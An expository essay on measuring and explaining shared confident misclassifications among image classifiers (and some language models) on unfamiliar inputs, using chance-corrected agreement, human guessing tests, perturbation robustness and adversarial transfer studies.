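Two networks may choose the same wrong class because both use it often. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) describes a classifier of surgical instruments that favoured the label "Grasper" for instruments from another source. When it chose this label, it gave it an average probability of 94.0% on the unfamiliar images and 79.1% on familiar ones. If two networks each labelled 90% of a set of pictures "Grasper", they would agree on at least 81% of them by chance.

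Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, correct for this with a measure they call misclassification agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k b_k .$$

Here p_o is the share of jointly misclassified pictures on which networks A and B choose the same class. Network A assigns a share a_k of the jointly misclassified pictures to class k, and B assigns a share b_k, so p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

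Error consistency, an older measure introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), compares which pictures two networks get wrong. It is undefined for objects of new classes because every answer is wrong, so the observed and expected overlap are both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0.

The following numbers are invented. Network A is at least 95% confident about 1,000 unfamiliar pictures, and it calls 50% of them "bird", 30% "cat" and 20% "truck". Network B calls 60% of the same pictures "bird", 20% "cat" and 20% "truck". The agreement expected by chance is

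$$0.5\times0.6+0.3\times0.2+0.2\times0.2=0.40 .$$

Assuming that both networks use ten classes equally often would have given a chance agreement of 0.10, which is far too low. If the networks actually agree on 58% of the pictures, κ is 0.18/0.60 = 0.30. In the simplest model, both networks respond to a common cause in some pictures and always agree on those, and they agree on the rest only by chance. About 300 pictures would then have a common cause.

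People now choose among four labels for each picture. One is A's answer, and the other three also fit something in the picture. They pick A's answer 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The same correction gives 0.15/0.75 = 0.20, or about 200 pictures with a cue that people can identify. The 300 pictures with a common cause could include anywhere from none to all of these 200, which leaves between 100 and 300 that people can't explain.

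With enough networks and people, researchers could identify the unexplained pictures individually. Suppose a slight blur lowers A's confidence on these pictures from 0.97 to 0.62, but only to 0.93 on familiar pictures that started with the same gap between the two largest logits. Suppose also that confidence on the unexplained pictures is 0.85 for the matched ordinary network and 0.50 for the robust one. These results would be good evidence that imperceptible patterns contribute to between 10% and 30% of A's confident errors. If the robust network's confidence were also 0.85, that evidence would be much weaker.

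Finally, 150 of the 1,000 pictures have a larger feature norm than 99% of the familiar pictures that the network classifies with equal confidence. We would expect about 10 if both groups had similar norms, so output arithmetic may explain the network's confidence on roughly 140 of the 150.

The correction for chance can also hide a common cause. If every image from a new hospital had the same faint pattern that both networks associate with "Grasper", both would use that label often, and the formula would count their agreement as chance. The uncorrected agreement should therefore be reported too.

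### Errors that networks share

Networks can agree because of an obvious resemblance. The viceroy butterfly is not an ImageNet class, but it looks very much like the monarch, which is. Every classifier that Galil and colleagues tested labeled more than half of the viceroys "monarch".

*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) reports that 105 networks called one picture of a viceroy butterfly a "fox squirrel". Both animals are orange-brown, a similarity people can see, but the agreement alone can't show whether the networks relied on the colour or on a fainter pattern. Agreement across all networks seems limited to the hardest cases. When the researchers sorted unfamiliar classes by difficulty for each network, only the hardest group contained any class common to every network.

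*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet networks on microscope images and on rangoli, South Asian art made of geometric and floral patterns. Within each kind of image, the networks' answers were spread over many unrelated labels. This is evidence against a single pattern that makes the networks give every rangoli the same label, though two networks could still agree on the label for each individual rangoli.

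Evidence on network design and training method is mixed. On the photographs of ImageNet-A, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found that Inception's wrong answers matched those of other convolutional networks less closely than those networks' wrong answers matched each other. But *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reports that networks trained with and without labels fail on the same pictures as consistently as networks within either group do. Li, Wang and colleagues had found that adversarial examples rarely transfer between networks trained by these different methods. This suggests that ordinary errors depend less than adversarial ones on patterns tied to one training method, although networks that fail on the same picture may choose different wrong classes.

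Some images are also harder than others. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 skin images that every network in the study misclassified, compared with the 0 to 3 expected if all images were equally hard. Blurry images, wrong labels and shared misleading patterns could each produce this result.

People also share errors. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people and networks on photographs distorted in many ways. Under mild distortion, people often chose the same wrong class, which the researchers attribute to "false leads" in the picture. Some of these also misled networks. People agreed on wrong answers less often when the distortion was severe. Agreement between people was generally higher than between people and networks, so agreement between people is a better standard for the guessing test than perfect agreement.

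Language models also share errors, but this is weak evidence for or against imperceptible patterns because people can read the whole question. On questions with three wrong options, two models guessing at random would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time when both were wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement on wrong answers, especially between models from the same company or with the same architecture. Two closely related models agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong.

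Models from different families can still make the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used probes to read from a model's activations whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, two models from the same family wrongly agreed 9.8% of the time, and two from different families 8.9%. With another kind, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

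*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) comes closest to measuring confident errors. It compared the answers of GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and tested their agreement against shuffled answers, which preserve how often each model picks each option. The models were confident in many of the wrong answers they shared. But one comparison used only 12 questions and was not statistically significant, and on another question every model gave the same answer and was marked wrong, possibly because of an error in the answer key.

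### What small changes reveal

Small changes to a picture tend to lower a network's confidence more easily when the picture is unfamiliar. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes to each picture that lowered the network's confidence, then used the lowest confidence they found to judge whether the picture was unfamiliar. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this cut the false positive rate for CIFAR-100 pictures from 53.1% to 38.2%, although the AUROC rose only from 0.872 to 0.882. On a robust network, the false positive rate fell from 44.9% to 30.9%.

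So even a robust network's confidence on unfamiliar pictures can be fragile, because the network has learned to resist changes only to familiar ones. Liang and colleagues had earlier proposed a method that makes small changes to a picture to raise the network's confidence. In tests by Chen and colleagues, this method had an average false positive rate of 63.8%, worse than the 37.2% for plain softmax confidence. They explain that the method increases false confidence on unfamiliar pictures that resemble the known classes.

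These changes were computed to have a large effect. Mild changes chosen without using the network's weights reveal less. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* rotated pictures by two degrees, blurred them, compressed them, added noise, and adjusted brightness and contrast. Among familiar pictures that the network classified with at least 90% confidence, the share of changes that left its answer the same predicted errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.508), though there were only about 15 errors per run.

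The main reason is that a change can alter the answer only if

$$\gamma\le\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert,$$

where γ is the gap between the two largest logits and Δ is the change in the logits. At 95% confidence the gap is at least 2.94, so the logits must move by at least 2.08. Whether an answer survives therefore depends heavily on how confident it was to begin with. Among pictures with similar gaps, the size of the movement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.515. For this reason, the experiment should compare pictures with equal logit gaps and record how far the logits move as well as whether the answer changes.

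Blur was much more useful on noisy pictures. On CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, consistency under blur alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the logit gap. Blur removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on that noise. A changed answer could also reveal reliance on fine detail in unfamiliar pictures, but blur removes visible edges too. Adding noise would be a useful second test because it disturbs faint patterns but leaves most outlines recognisable.

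The benefit was small or absent on unfamiliar objects. The combined consistency score separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.844, slightly below the 0.853 of softmax confidence. A score based only on added noise reached 0.910 on house numbers, compared with 0.890 for softmax confidence.

A network's answer can also stay the same after small changes to a picture that contains no cue for it. In the same study, networks trained on retinal scans rarely recognised drusen, a type of deposit that made up 8% of the training scans. One network identified only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other wrong answers. It gave these answers partly because it had learned to favour common classes. Researchers should therefore test networks trained on balanced sets, or correct the logits for class frequency, before taking stability as a sign of a visible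 cue.

### Results that would count against imperceptible patterns

The strongest evidence against imperceptible patterns as the explanation would be that people can guess most of the shared errors, even when the other labels also fit the picture, and that the robust network is as confident in those errors as the matched ordinary one. Such patterns might still add a little confidence, but the errors would not depend on them. It would also count against the explanation if networks of the same design and training method agreed on their errors no more often than chance, especially if a student network couldn't learn the real classes from the errors.

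If the network's confidence survived blur and noise, that would be weaker evidence against the explanation that it relies on patterns people cannot see. Frequency shortcuts are hard to notice but seem to withstand small changes, so people's guesses might be the only measurement that distinguishes them from visible cues. People can also miss a visible cue, as some did with the orange curve in the "volcano" picture. Asking people what the picture resembles, then covering the part they describe and measuring the network's confidence again, would help distinguish a missed cue from a pattern they cannot see.

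Imperceptible patterns and quirks are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both can produce fragile answers that people can't guess and that a robust network doesn't share. High agreement between networks would suggest imperceptible patterns rather than quirks, since Ilyas and colleagues expect classifiers trained on the same kind of data to learn similar non-robust features. But high agreement may also point to visible features, because *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* found that adversarial examples made with a slightly robust network transfer better than those made with an ordinary one.

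Disagreement between networks about the wrong class is no more decisive than agreement. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) attacked a ResNet-18 and checked which classes a VGG-16 predicted for the same images. When the attack also fooled the VGG-16, it predicted the same wrong class as the ResNet-18 in 63% of cases and a different wrong class in the rest.

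They then altered each picture with a single change that pushed two networks towards different classes, and trained new networks on the altered pictures, using either the first network's classes or the second's as labels. When the two original networks were ResNet-18s that started from the same weights, a new ResNet-18 reached 50.1% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 pictures with one set of labels and 59.2% with the other. One picture can therefore contain useful non-robust features of two classes, and each network may respond to those of a different class. But when the original networks were a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, one new network scored 10.2%, which is about chance.

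### Why several causes may each have a share

A single set of errors can have several causes. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) measured how much the networks in an ensemble disagreed about each picture. The networks chose the same wrong class for some misclassified pictures and split between several classes for others. The study suggests that colour and texture correlations may mislead networks when a picture lacks the usual features of its class. An average over both groups would describe neither well, so the experiment should report results for each picture as well as for the whole set.

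Causes can also combine within one picture. Suppose a picture given to a two-class network has a grassy background that adds 2 to the logit gap for "horse" and a faint texture that adds 2.5. Together they give a confidence of 0.989. The background alone would give 0.88 and the texture alone 0.92, so removing either one brings the picture below the 95% threshold. Temperature scaling that divided the logits by 2 would also do so, lowering the confidence to 0.90. If researchers count the errors that disappear when they remove each cause, they will count this error three times, under background, texture and logit scale, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.
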